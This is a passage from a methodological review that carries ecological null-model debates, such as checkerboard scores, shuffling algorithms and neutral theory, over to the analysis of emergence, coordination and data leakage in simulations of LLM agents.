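where r₁ and r₂ are the numbers of islands that each species occupies and S is the number they share. A and C occupy three and two islands and share none, so they score 3 × 2 = 6. A and E share two of their three islands each and score 1. A and B score 0, because B lives only where A also lives. The score counts the small checkerboards that a pair forms, which is also the number of swaps open to that pair. The score for a whole table is the average over all pairs, here 1.7.

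This table is small enough to count every alternative. There are 236 tables with the same row and column totals, and their average score is 1.55. Of these, 56 score at least 1.7, so p is 56/236, or 0.24, and the table gives no sign of competition. A and C form a perfect checkerboard, but if they had been placed at random on three and two of the six islands, they would have shared no island one time in five.

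### When the totals contain the effect

Diamond and Gilpin objected that a test using a shuffle like this can fail to detect even a perfect checkerboard. Suppose two competing species divide ten islands, with five islands each. If the shuffle preserves the number of islands per species and the number of species per island, every shuffled island must also have exactly one species. All 252 possible tables, including the real one, are therefore perfect checkerboards with a C-score of 25, so p is 1.

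If the shuffle instead preserves only the row totals, an island may have both species or neither. For any placement of one species, only one of the 252 placements of the other leaves no island shared, so p is 0.004. Fixing the column totals had hidden the effect of competition, because competition was why each island had only one species.

Diamond and Gilpin also objected that Connor and Simberloff had pooled all the species in an archipelago. Competition should matter mainly within a guild, a group of species that live in similar ways. An archipelago with 100 species has 4,950 pairs, so five strongly competing pairs would hardly change the average over all pairs.

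Robert Colwell and David Winkler named the broader problem the "Narcissus effect" in 1984. It occurs when researchers build a null model from data that the process under test has already filtered, so the null model includes the effects of that process. For example, a mainland might have sixteen bird species in eight pairs of rivals, with only one species from each pair living on a nearby archipelago because the rival that arrived first kept the other out. If ecologists shuffle only the eight species on the archipelago, no shuffled island can contain a pair of rivals, so the real islands look ordinary. If they draw eight species at random from the mainland, they will get one from each pair only 256 times in 12,870, or about 2% of the time.

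Drawing the species pool from the mainland carries the opposite risk. Some species may be missing from the islands because they cannot cross the water, and researchers using the null model could then mistake their absence for an effect of competition. Choosing the pool therefore requires some knowledge of the birds.

Colwell and Winkler concluded that a null test always compares data with "patterns generated by a particular model of the world", never with randomness as such (quoted in McClain 2007). McClain discusses an example in which randomness itself creates a striking pattern. If ecologists place species' ranges at random along a coast, the middle will usually have the most species. A range that covers half the coast, for instance, must include the midpoint wherever it lies. A peak in the middle is therefore weak evidence that conditions are better there. Even ecologists who agree on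 the basic way to place ranges may disagree about how to generate the null pattern.

### Nine ways to shuffle

Gotelli tested how much these choices matter. A shuffle can fix the species totals, ignore them, or use them as probabilities, in which case a common species tends to stay common but may not keep its exact total. It can treat the island totals in the same three ways, which gives nine algorithms.

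To measure false positives, Gotelli generated random tables with the dimensions and totals of real data on 17 species of finch on 19 West Indian islands. The species in these tables did not interact, so a sound test should have found a significant pattern only about 10% of the time, 5% in each direction. The actual rates, averaged over four statistics (three where both totals are fixed), were as follows:

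| Treatment of species totals | Islands equally likely | Islands weighted by their totals | Island totals fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species equally likely | 49% | 43% | 70% |
| Species weighted by their totals | 43% | 40% | 57% |
| Species totals fixed | 6% | 14% | 6% |

The false positives came mainly from allowing the species totals to vary. Real species differ greatly in how widespread they are, and a null model that removes this difference will make a table look unusual even if the species do not interact.

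Gotelli overstates the case in describing all three algorithms with fixed species totals as "invulnerable" to false positives, since the one that weights islands by their totals had a false-positive rate of 27% with the C-score. The comparison also somewhat favored fixed species totals, because three of Gotelli's four recipes for a random table preserved those totals. Gotelli saw no way to decide in advance which recipe was most valid and averaged over all four.

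To test for false negatives, Gotelli started with an artificial table of 20 species and 20 islands in which 100 of the 190 species pairs formed perfect checkerboards, then gradually moved species to random islands. Counts of perfect checkerboards often lost significance almost at once, because a pair stops counting as soon as its two species share a single island. The C-score, tested with the totals for each species and each island held fixed, remained significant until about half of the table's entries had changed places.

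This partly answers Diamond and Gilpin. Fixed totals can hide competition completely, as they do with two species on ten islands, but they don't necessarily hide it in a larger table where many combinations remain possible.

The real finches show how far the answer depends on the null model. They formed 91 perfect checkerboards and had a C-score of 3.79. Each p-value below is the probability of a value at least that high:

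| Algorithm | Expected checkerboards | p | Expected C-score | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete shuffle | 71.2 | 0.001 | 7.21 | 1.000 |
| Species totals fixed | 94.9 | 0.873 | 2.93 | below 0.001 |
| Both totals fixed | 89.3 | 0.239 | 2.75 | below 0.001 |

A complete shuffle makes the number of perfect checkerboards look high and the C-score look extremely low, possibly because some species are rare. A finch that lives on one island can easily share no islands with another species, but it can add little to a score that multiplies the two species' island totals. When the shuffle preserves how widespread each finch is, the number of perfect checkerboards looks ordinary and the C-score shows that the species share islands less often than chance would predict.

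The right null model also depends on how researchers collected the data. Gotelli analyzed ants from 25 small traps in a Virginia field, 13 of which caught none. An algorithm that weights traps by their catch treats an empty trap as a place where no ant could live, and never fills it. This crowds the shuffled ants into the other traps, so the real ants look as if they avoid each other (p = 0.007). But the field was fairly uniform, and a trap may have been empty by chance. When Gotelli treated all traps as equally likely to catch ants, the evidence of avoidance disappeared (p = 0.68).

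In 1993, Fox and Brown reported significant patterns among desert rodents, using a null model that implicitly treated all species as equally common. The patterns were no longer significant in two later analyses that accounted for how common the species were and where they lived.

Gotelli recommends fixing both totals for lists of species on islands, and fixing only the species totals for standardized samples such as the ant traps. He also recommends comparing the results of several null models, because the differences show which assumptions matter. Researchers who do this may be tempted to search for a null model that gives the result they want, and if they do, the p-values lose their strict meaning.

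### Null models and neutral models

Ecologists can also remove competition by simulating the history of a community. In the neutral theory that Stephen Hubbell published in 2001, every individual has the same chance of giving birth, dying, migrating or founding a new species, regardless of its species. For example, in a forest with room for 1,000 trees, each tree that dies is replaced by a seedling, usually from another tree in the forest and occasionally from outside. Some species spread and others disappear by luck alone, a process called ecological drift.

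*Null versus neutral models* (Gotelli and McGill, 2006) describes three differences between the neutral model and the null models it resembles. First, the neutral model treats all species as equivalent, while null models usually preserve some differences between species, such as how widespread they are. Second, the neutral model requires migration and speciation rates, which ecologists can hardly ever measure, while a null model takes its constraints directly from the data. Third, many supporters of the neutral model treat it as a literal account of how communities form, whereas a null model is a statistical description of what to expect without a certain mechanism.

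These differences affect what researchers can conclude when a null model fails. If a community departs from a shuffle that preserves species totals, the species probably do not occur independently of one another. If it departs from the neutral model, the species might be interacting, or some might be better suited to the place than others.

The unknown rates also make success hard to interpret. Researchers often choose the migration rate that gives the best fit and then test the model on the same data, which favors the model. In one of the few attempts to estimate a parameter independently, Ricklefs estimated the number of trees in neotropical forests and combined it with Hubbell's figure for diversity. The model then implied that an average tree species would go extinct after nine generations, which most ecologists would consider impossibly short.

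The neutral model can even produce the pattern that Diamond attributed to competition. Seeds and young animals in the model do not travel far, so each species forms patches, and species with different patches rarely meet. In 2004, Ulrich ran standard null tests on tables generated by a neutral model and found that some showed significant segregation.

The effect is larger in most real communities than in the neutral model. Ulrich's neutral tables had a C-score about 0.5 standard deviations above the null average, compared with an average of 2.67 in 96 published tables and 3.65 for birds. Gotelli and McGill conclude that drift of this kind cannot explain the segregation in most real data, although it might for some parasites of marine fish, whose average was 0.35. So Diamond was right that many species share fewer sites than chance would predict. Whether competition is the cause remains open,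 because species with different habitats also segregate.

Random traders resemble neutral models more than they resemble shuffled tables, because they all follow one rule and generate an entire history from it. However, their designers can set every rate themselves.

### The same swap, applied to animal societies

Biologists who study animal societies later adopted the checkerboard swap, which led to a similar dispute. Their table lists observed groups instead of islands, and individual animals instead of species. Swapping animals between groups preserves the size of each group and the number of times observers saw each animal, but removes any preference for particular companions. If the real animals meet the same companions more often than the shuffled ones do, they are not associating at random.

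Weiss, Franks and colleagues (2020), in *Common datastream permutations of animal social network data*, accept this use of the swap but object to a popular extension of it. Suppose researchers want to know whether older animals have more companions. They fit a line relating companionship to age, then compare its slope with the slopes from shuffled data. They want to test the hypothesis that age makes no difference in a society that may have loners and popular animals for other reasons. But the shuffle produces a society in which no animal has any social preferences.

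The error comes from the spread of the data. The slope of the line is

slope = correlation × (standard deviation of companionship / standard deviation of age)

In the shuffled society, the animals differ less in how many companions they have, so the slopes are smaller even though the chance correlations with age are as large as before. If shuffling halves the standard deviation of companionship and the slopes follow a normal distribution, a test with a nominal error rate of 5% will find a significant effect of age about 33% of the time when there is none.

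Weiss and colleagues confirmed the problem by simulating societies with real social preferences, then giving each animal a random trait that had played no part in its relationships. The swap method produced a false link with this trait in up to nearly half of cases. A "node-label" permutation, which leaves the network intact and shuffles the traits among the animals, had an error rate of about 5%.

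Node-label permutation also has a weakness, because it treats the observed network as accurate. Farine and Carter (2021), in *Permutation tests for hypothesis testing with animal social network data*, mention a study of guineafowl in which young birds had a mark only on the right wing, while adults had leg bands that observers could see from any side. Observers would miss many of the young birds' meetings, and shuffling ages on the finished network would not correct this. Farine (2017), in *A guide to null models for animal social network analysis*, had recommended permuting the raw observations because this accounts for such biases.

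Farine and Carter therefore combine the two methods. They first swap the raw observations many times, within the same places and periods, and find each animal's median number of companions in the shuffled data. An animal with 12 observed companions and a median of 9 gets a deviation score of 3. They then shuffle the trait values among the animals to test whether the trait is related to these scores. In simulations where swapping alone gave false positives more than 30% of the time, this "double permutation" kept the rate at 5%. Farine and Carter call their remedy imperfect and suggest several alternatives.

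Hart, Weiss and colleagues (2022) later argued that common permutation methods do not control for non-independence, which arises in networks because every relationship involves two animals and so affects both animals' measurements. *The performance of permutations and exponential random graph models* compares permutation with a family of statistical models of whole networks, and reports that both performed consistently well on pairwise interactions but worse on data from animals seen in groups. By analogy, a record of which AI agent replied to which may be safer to analyze than a record of which agents posted in the same thread.

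### What to hold fixed in an agent experiment

Researchers who build a baseline for LLM agents face the same choice as ecologists with their row and column totals. They must decide which features the baseline shares with the real agents, and a mistake in either direction can change the result:

| Feature | Risk if the baseline keeps it | Risk if the baseline drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs | Hides an effect if the agents' own interaction shaped the payoffs | Makes a result of the incentives look like a result of intelligence |
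| Prompt | Hides an effect if the prompt contains other agents' messages | Makes obedience to instructions look like self-organization |
| Option menu | Hides a convention if the menu lists only the options that survived | Makes one model's habits look like agreement between agents |
| Memory | Hides influence that reached an agent through its memories | Makes a private routine look like coordination |
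| Exposure | Hides influence if agents changed whom they read in response to others | Makes agents that sought out similar company look as if they persuaded one another |

A baseline that treats every option on the menu as equally likely can be far too low. Suppose agents choose among ten names. Two agents that choose uniformly at random agree 10% of the time. But suppose the underlying model leads agents to choose one name 80% of the time and a second name 20% of the time, even when they are alone. Two such agents agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time without ever having met. Compared with the uniform baseline, they seem to have a strong convention.

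To correct this, it is safer to take the random agents' name frequencies from copies of the real agents that have not interacted, which serve as the mainland list, than from the end of the experiment. Suppose the real agents began with an even split between two names and reached 80 to 20 by talking to one another. Random agents given the final frequencies would also agree 68% of the time, so the comparison would miss the convention, much as a null model built from the list of surviving birds misses past competition.

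Payoffs need similar care when agents help create them. In a market, a researcher could replace one seller with a random one and replay the other sellers' recorded prices. The random seller would then face realistic payoffs, but the recorded prices may already include punishment for an earlier price cut. If the other sellers can instead respond to the random seller, the baseline no longer contains that history, but it also measures the random seller's effect on them.

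When agents have memory, a careful shuffle can preserve effects of interaction that it is meant to remove. Riedl's time shift, for example, leaves each agent's series of guesses intact. If an agent became cautious because the group kept overshooting the target, its caution remains in the shifted data and counts as a private habit. Comparing its guesses with those of an agent that received no group feedback would reveal the change.

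Exposure is the hardest feature to control for after the data are collected, because agents on an open platform often choose what they read. Randomly rewiring the network removes both the influence of an agent's contacts and the shared interests that brought them together. Experimenters can separate these two effects by assigning contacts at random from the start, which ecologists can seldom do with birds.

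Researchers can also test a baseline before relying on it. Gotelli and Ulrich (2012) recommend trying null models on artificial data with known amounts of pattern and randomness. For agents, researchers could simulate one population that copies its neighbors at a known rate and another that never copies, with the same prompts, menus and contacts. If the test finds influence where nobody copies, the baseline leaves out something that matters. If it misses copying at a rate the researcher would care about, the baseline probably preserves too much of the data's structure, or the experiment is too small.

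## The case for measuring emergence directly

Economists and ecologists use mindless models to find out how much of a pattern is left to explain. Complexity scientists, by contrast, study how order arises from many interacting parts. If a mindless model reproduces that order with a simple rule, they regard the rule as an explanation of the emergence, not as evidence against it.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, use "emergence" in its usual sense of global order from local interaction. The parts don't need to be clever, and in the standard examples they are not. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, list flocks, which form when each bird avoids crowding its neighbors, matches their direction and stays near them, and the stripes that appear when two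 chemicals diffuse at different speeds. Even Barrie and Törnberg (2025), who doubt some reports of emergence among LLM agents, accept in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that agents with simple rules can settle on a shared word without central coordination.

### Schelling's neighborhoods

The best-known example in social science is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of residential segregation. Households of two colors live on a grid, and a household moves to a nearby empty spot if too few of its neighbors share its color.

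Suppose a household stays as long as at least a third of its eight neighbors share its color. With three such neighbors, it stays even though it is in the minority. If one of the three leaves and a household of the other color moves in, the share falls from 37.5% to 25%, and the household moves too. Its departure lowers the share for any remaining neighbors of its color, and some of them may leave too. Through these moves, the grid ends up far more segregated than any household requires.

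If a town of LLM agents segregated in the same way, Schelling's model would show that the pattern does not require language or reasoning. It would also show how local moves can divide a town without strong prejudice or a planner.

However, a rule that can produce a pattern may not be what actually causes it. A law that assigned houses by color would also segregate the grid, but nobody would call the result emergent. Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, use an example from the philosopher Carl Craver. Two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can be used to multiply numbers, but most people do not multiply that way.

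Zhao and his coauthors sort simulations into four levels:

- **Level 0:** a sandbox with no defined pattern to explain.
- **Level 1:** a simulation that reproduces a defined pattern.
- **Level 2:** a simulation with a stated hypothesis about which real process each part represents.
- **Level 3:** a simulation whose hypothesis has supporting evidence.

They place Schelling's model at level 2, as a "how-possibly" model, because its thresholds do not come from data such as census surveys. Many LLM simulations have weaker support. In a review of 35 papers that Zhao and colleagues cite, 22 relied mainly on whether the agents' behavior looked believable. Some papers also treated evidence about single agents as evidence about the society. For instance, an agent may share news in keeping with its assigned personality, but this does not show that false news spreads through the simulated network as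 it does among people.

The levels are hard to apply consistently. When two reviewers rated 15 papers, their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.50 for claims about single agents and only 0.26 for claims about the whole society.

### Definitions that disagree

For Krakauer and colleagues, emergence requires at least a "coarse-grained" description, which leaves out the details of the parts but still predicts what the system will do. For example, engineers can predict how water flows through a pipe from its pressure and volume, without following each molecule. Besides finding a striking pattern, researchers have to identify the local mechanism and show that the simpler description predicts the system's behavior.

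*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) proposes a stricter and more measurable condition for emergence. To count as emergent, a system has to provide synergistic information about the results that matter for its task, meaning information that the parts provide together but none provides alone.

Their condition builds on mutual information, which measures in bits how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

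I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains once X is known. If Y is the result of a fair coin flip, H(Y) is 1 bit. I(X; Y) is then 1 bit if X reveals the result and 0 if X is unrelated to it.

With two sources, the information about an outcome can be unique to one source, redundant because both provide it, or synergistic. Two coins can illustrate all three:

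| Outcome to predict | Bits from coin 1 | Bits from coin 2 | Bits from both | Type of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How coin 1 landed | 1 | 0 | 1 | Unique |
| How both landed, if they are rigged to match | 1 | 1 | 1 | Redundant |
| Whether two fair coins differ (XOR) | 0 | 0 | 1 | Synergistic |

In the last row, the chance that the two coins differ is still one half after seeing one of them. All the information about whether they differ comes from seeing both together, which settles the question.

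Most real cases are mixtures, which researchers separate with three equations:

I(X₁; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁

I(X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₂

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

The equations have four unknowns and no single solution until someone defines one of them. Researchers disagree about how to do this, and the amount of synergy depends on the definition they choose, even in simple cases. Suppose a lamp lights only if two coins both land heads. Each coin alone gives 0.311 bits of information about the lamp, and both together give 0.811. A common method sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two individual amounts, which leaves 0.5 bits of synergy. Another method, which Riedl and Rosas work through for the same lamp, counts only the information about the lamp that one could reveal without revealing anything about either coin separately.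 This method gives 0.311 bits of synergy.

### A practical criterion

The full decomposition becomes unmanageable with six or more parts, so researchers often use a shortcut:

Ψ = I(V_t; V_{t+ℓ}) − Σ I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+ℓ})

V_t describes the whole group at time t, X_{k,t} is the state of agent k, and ℓ is the time lag, often one round. The first term measures how well the group's present state predicts its future state. The second adds up how well each agent's present state, taken alone, predicts the group's future state. If Ψ is positive, the group's state contains predictive information that the agents' states do not provide separately.

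Very simple programs can achieve a high score. Suppose a coin is flipped each round and two programs read the result. The first displays it, and the second displays it in odd rounds and the opposite in even rounds. Let V be whether the displays match. V alternates, so its present value gives 1 bit about its next value. Each display alone looks like a fair coin and gives no information about V's next value, so Ψ = 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. This is the maximum for a yes-or-no variable, even though neither program observes the other. A positive score can therefore come from a shared signal, and researchers need a suitable null model to rule this out.

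A negative score is also hard to interpret, because the criterion subtracts redundant information once for every agent. If ten agents alternate between high and low in lockstep, each fully predicts the group's next move, so Ψ = 1 − 10 = −9.

This penalty makes the two definitions of emergence conflict. When a whole population has settled on one name for an object, observing any single member is enough to learn that name. The information is therefore redundant, although the convention is a textbook case of emergence in Flint Ashery's sense. Synergy may have been involved in reaching agreement, but a measure of synergy could miss the agreement itself. Such a measure is better suited to groups whose members must do different things.

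### Ten agents and a hidden number

Riedl's game is a task of this kind. Ten agents separately choose a whole number from 0 to 50, without knowing how many others are playing, and their guesses must add up to a hidden target.

Identical agents usually fail. If the target is 127 and all ten agents guess 12, the total is 120. If they all guess 13, it is 130. They can only succeed by guessing different numbers, for example with seven agents at 13 and three at 12. People reliably solve the game by taking on different roles.

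In the main experiment, Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three prompts:

- **Plain:** the rules, plus advice to search by guessing the midpoint of the remaining range.
- **Persona:** the same text, plus a different invented character for each agent.
- **Theory of mind:** the persona text, plus an instruction to consider what the others might guess.

Success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions. The measures of coordination did differ, though not all in the same direction:

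| Measure | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical criterion above shuffled data (p) | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 |
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Information that three agents jointly give about the group's next error, above shuffled data (p) | 0.974 | 0.846 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

Synergy between pairs of agents was most common with personas alone and least common with the theory-of-mind prompt. But with that prompt, the agents' guesses were much more informative about where the group was heading. Differences between agents were also more consistent with personas, and most consistent with the theory-of-mind prompt. Riedl interprets this as a shift from a loose collection of agents to an integrated group with complementary roles.

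The prompt may explain part of this shift. In it, Riedl told agents to consider whether others were guessing higher or lower and to "adapt your own adjustment to complement the group". Because he assigned the prompts at random, the experiment is good evidence that the wording changed how the groups behaved, but weaker evidence that the agents discovered complementary roles for themselves.

The link to performance is also modest. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but their combination did (p = 0.014). The estimated effect of the theory-of-mind prompt on performance through increased synergy fell just short of significance (p = 0.053).

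### Shuffles and a coordination-free baseline

To locate the source of the synergy, Riedl shuffled guesses between agents and across time, and added a baseline without coordination. In this baseline, each program runs a fixed midpoint search without accounting for the fact that others may be changing their guesses too. Groups of these programs swing between too high and too low, and generally succeed only if the target is divisible by the size of the group. Riedl subtracted their expected behavior from that of the LLM agents and tested what remained.

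The choice of baseline could reverse the result. Most of the analyses sorted guesses into two categories, high and low. When Riedl used three categories, the tests for synergy between pairs gave these p-values:

| What the analysis removed first | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| A straight-line trend over time | 0.0004 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.991 |
| The behavior of the midpoint-search programs | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |

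Only the plain and persona groups showed synergy after the trend was removed, and only the theory-of-mind groups showed it after the programs' behavior was removed. Riedl considers the second test stricter and attributes the 0.991 to sparse data. That may be correct, but a p-value of 0.025 in one of three conditions is much weaker support than the tiny p-values from the main tests.

Programs with some randomness would be a harder baseline to beat. Suppose ten programs have narrowed their choices to 12 and 13, and each now flips a coin every round. They total 127 whenever exactly seven choose 13, which has a probability of 120/1,024, or 12%. Their chance of hitting 127 at least once in ten rounds is about 71%, without any roles or coordination. They would do much worse with a target of 121, which they would hit in only 1% of rounds.

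Noise may have helped the LLM agents in the same way. In 7,150 preliminary games, Riedl varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Raising it from 0 to 1 increased the odds of success by about 50%, while each additional group member lowered the odds by about 8%.

### Results from other models

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. The last column combines the evidence from all of a model's groups on the practical criterion:

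| Model | Success, plain | Success, persona | Success, theory of mind | Combined p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% | 0.015 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% | 0.662 |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% | 0.0002 |

All four models passed the combined test for synergy between pairs, including the small Llama model, whose groups mostly failed at the game. Groups can evidently have some synergy and still perform poorly. Results on the practical criterion were less consistent. Gemini's groups succeeded at the game most often but did not pass the combined test on this criterion, although they passed a separate test of the typical group in the persona and theory-of-mind conditions.

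Qwen3, a reasoning model, had an unusual problem in which an agent could get stuck rereading the instructions in an endless loop. For example, it might learn that 8 was too low and 9 too high but overlook that the other agents had changed their guesses too. Riedl reduced the problem by adding a fixed rule to the prompt, instructing agents to repeat their previous guess if they reconsidered more than once.

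### How 3.5% can be highly significant

One result for GPT-4.1 looks contradictory. On the practical criterion, only about 3.5% of the 600 groups (about 21) had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 30 expected by chance. Yet the combined p-value was below 10⁻¹⁶, both overall and within each condition.

Riedl combined the p-values with Fisher's method, which uses all of them and not just those below 0.05:

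F = −2 × Σ ln(pᵢ)

If none of n groups has an effect, F averages 2n, with a standard deviation of 2√n. For the 200 groups in one condition, the average is 400 and the standard deviation is about 28. If every group had a p-value of 0.18, none would be significant alone, but F would be 686, about ten standard deviations above the average, and the combined p-value would be below 10⁻¹⁶. Many weak results in the same direction can add up to very strong evidence that something differs from the null model.

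A few extreme groups probably don't explain the result. With 200 shuffles, the usual formula cannot give a p-value below 1/201. Even if 21 groups had reached that limit and the rest had followed chance, F for all 600 groups would be about 1,198, close to the 1,200 expected with no effect. The exception would be a formula that allows p-values of zero, since a single zero makes F infinite.

The scores suggest a small shift across most groups. At least three quarters of the groups scored 0.1 or more above the median of their shuffled copies, and the typical difference was 0.187. Part of this shift came from gradual change during the game. When Riedl removed a straight-line trend from each agent's guesses, the typical difference fell to 0.073, and at least a quarter of the groups scored below that median.

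Fisher's method assumes that p-values are evenly spread when there is no effect. A shuffle can violate this assumption in every group at once if it destroys something that all the groups share. Riedl shuffled short blocks of rounds, which disrupts slow trends as well as coordination, so a low combined p-value could come from either. But the typical score stayed above zero after the trend was removed, and also after the midpoint programs' behavior was removed, so a trend is probably not the whole explanation.

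The share of groups with p-values below 0.05 is a poor guide to the combined p-value. With three categories of guesses, 5.8% of the GPT-4.1 groups were below 0.05, and the combined p-value was again below 10⁻¹⁶. For the small Llama model, the share was 3.3% and the combined p-value was 1. Most of the Llama groups must have scored lower than their shuffled copies, which would make sense if their members moved up and down together, because the criterion penalizes redundancy.

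The practical criterion therefore supports the claim that GPT-4.1 groups have, on average, slightly more predictive structure than their shuffled copies, but it identifies few individual groups as integrated collectives. The pairwise test provides stronger evidence about individual groups, since about 32% were significant, compared with the 5% expected by chance.

### Synergy without intelligence

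Riedl cautions that synergy does not imply sophisticated cognition. It also arises among agents that learn only by repeating what earned them a reward, and in simple models of contagion. Researchers therefore have to compare a high synergy score with the scores of simpler agents in the same game before using it to support a claim about intelligence.

Riedl and Rosas also separate synergy in behavior from synergy in the mechanism behind it. Their ladder of evidence begins with detecting and locating synergy, then moves to identifying its cause, controlling it and predicting it. To establish a cause, they recommend changing something at random, such as a prompt or a component of the system, instead of relying on correlations.

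### Changing the mechanism instead of matching the pattern

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, applied this idea to simulated societies. Their method, RePair, adds one sentence describing a behavioral rule to every agent's profile, then compares the outcome with that of a matching simulation without the sentence. They repeat the comparison with different models and wordings, and check the agents' actions to see whether the proposed process took place.

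One of their four simulations adapts Schelling's problem. Households occupy 32 homes on a block in mid-century America, with a Black population share of 30% at the start, and each household chooses one action every half-year for ten years. The outcome is the difference between the rates at which white and Black households leave:

| Added preference or expectation | White households leaving per period | Black households leaving per period | Gap in percentage points |
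|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 3.4% | 2.4 |
| Dislike of being in the minority | 11.2% | 5.2% | 6.0 |
| Dislike of living beside other groups | 12.7% | 5.9% | 6.8 |
| Expectation that similar neighbors will leave | 10.4% | 5.9% | 4.5 |
| Wish for children to grow up among different people | 3.8% | 3.1% | 0.7 |

Each of three added sentences widened the gap, so a wide gap alone could not show which one caused it. The timing of departures helps distinguish them. Households that expected their neighbors to leave moved in period 7 on average, compared with nearly period 11 for households without an added sentence.

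The simulation's rules also affected whether households decided to move. When households could choose as many actions as they liked, they spent their turns on conversation and routine, and decisions to move appeared in only one of six test runs. When they had to choose a single action, decisions to move appeared in all six.

Across the four simulations, 12 of 23 rules had an effect in the predicted direction, with a 90% confidence interval entirely on that side of zero. If none of the rules had worked, about one would have passed this test by chance. But some effects depended heavily on wording. In a game where players could contribute to a shared fund, Liu and colleagues tried 26 ways of saying that a player dislikes ending up with less than others. Half of them had the opposite of the predicted effect.

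In several cases, the proposed process and the outcome did not change together. Adding a sentence about willingness to pay to make a point increased punishments by 15.6 per game, but players contributed slightly less often. In a simulation of group discussion, adding a sentence about speaking one's mind raised speaking turns from 2.5 to 6.2 without making opinions significantly more extreme.

The clearest case comes from a simulation that tested whether generosity spreads. Sixteen players moved between tables, contributed credits to a shared fund, and after each round saw what the others at their table had given. Adding a sentence saying that a player tends to do what people nearby were doing raised the average contribution by 1.76 credits, as a theory of contagion would predict. But in the first round, before anyone had seen another player's contribution, the average was 7.3 credits with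 the sentence and 5.7 without it. Imitation cannot explain that difference, so the players were responding to the sentence itself. Liu and colleagues conclude that a test of later contagion would have to vary what players can see of one another's contributions.

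## The case that models repeat what they have read or been told

In the simulation of spreading generosity, players gave more as soon as their prompt mentioned imitation, before they had seen anyone else give. Critics of LLM simulations suspect that many reported social patterns also arise because the prompt calls for them, or because the training data already contain the results that the experiment is meant to discover, a problem they call data leakage.

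Comparing agents with random players or with shuffled data cannot rule out that the agents are repeating what they have read or been told. Suppose twenty agents have all read that players in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate until the last round and then defect. Each follows this script and ignores its partner's moves. They cooperate 90% of the time, against 50% for players who flip a coin. They also all defect in the same round, so their behavior would look coordinated when compared with data in which each agent's moves have been shifted in time.

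### Asking the models what they know

Barrie and Törnberg raised this objection against a naming-game experiment by Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, in which agents earned 100 points for choosing the same name as their partner and lost 50 for choosing a different one. Whole populations came to agree on a name. (A separate objection, that the game's rules for updating each agent's list of names made agreement trivial, concerns the game and not the models' memory.)

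Barrie and Törnberg tested whether models recognized the game by describing it to 14 of them. They asked each model ten times whether the setup resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would converge globally. Most models identified a coordination game, in which players gain by making the same choice, and most advised repeating a successful choice. The models did worse on the question about global convergence, although many correctly predicted that the players would settle on a single option.

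These answers show that the models could have drawn on published research, but not that they did. A player can work out the best move from the payoffs in the prompt without having read about coordination games. The wording of the third question also presupposed that the game would converge, which was part of the answer.

Flint Ashery and colleagues replied by asking eight models, five times each, whether they were playing against one opponent or a whole population. All 40 answers were one opponent. The models' predictions of "global" convergence apparently referred to agreement between two players.

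The strategy the models recommended can prevent a population from agreeing. If 24 agents choose between two names, for example, early successes could leave 12 agents committed to each. Each agent would then share its name with 11 of its 23 possible partners and match 48% of the time, however long the game lasted. The real populations did reach agreement, so some agents must have given up names that had worked before.

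Flint Ashery and colleagues add that agents cannot learn from the literature on coordination games which of several equivalent names to choose. They accept that other games are more vulnerable to the objection that models repeat what they have read. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, and a rejection leaves both with nothing. When they informally tested this game in early 2024, most models said they had based their choices on existing research.

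The reply makes it unlikely that the agents were following a memorized script for the whole population. It does not show where each agent's own strategy came from, and Flint Ashery and colleagues see no problem if agents inferred from prior knowledge that a successful name is worth repeating. Both sides may be partly right, since the agents' habits may come from training and the population's agreement from their interaction. Barrie and Törnberg make the stronger suggestion that the agreement itself may only mirror the training data. If so, agents who have never met should choose the same name. They also point out that a similar problem arises with people, since economics students are more likely than others to reach equilibrium in coordination games.

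### Knowing a result without reproducing it

Both sides relied on models' descriptions of a game, which can be a poor guide to how they play it. *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) placed 15 models in a well-known asset market experiment. Human traders had produced price bubbles in five of its six markets. Four of the models (o3, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash) could name the original paper, but only o3 produced bubbles. Gemini 3 Flash always predicted the asset's fundamental price of 60, which traders can calculate from the dividend and interest rate in their instructions.

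*Bias Cascade* (2026) finds a similar gap across 30 tasks based on classic social science experiments. The best model scored 0.847 when judging the direction of an effect, but only 0.453 when its simulated people had to produce that effect.

Models also differ from people in consistent directions. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews studies in which LLMs made more equal offers than people in bargaining games and rejected fewer unfair ones. In one comparison, LLMs cooperated in 65% of Prisoner's Dilemma choices, against 37% for people. Models that repeated the human average would have cooperated much less, but the LLMs might have been repeating something else from their training data, such as advice that cooperation is wise.

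### Rerunning simulations without the hints

*The PIMMUR Principles* takes its name from six requirements for a valid simulation of human society:

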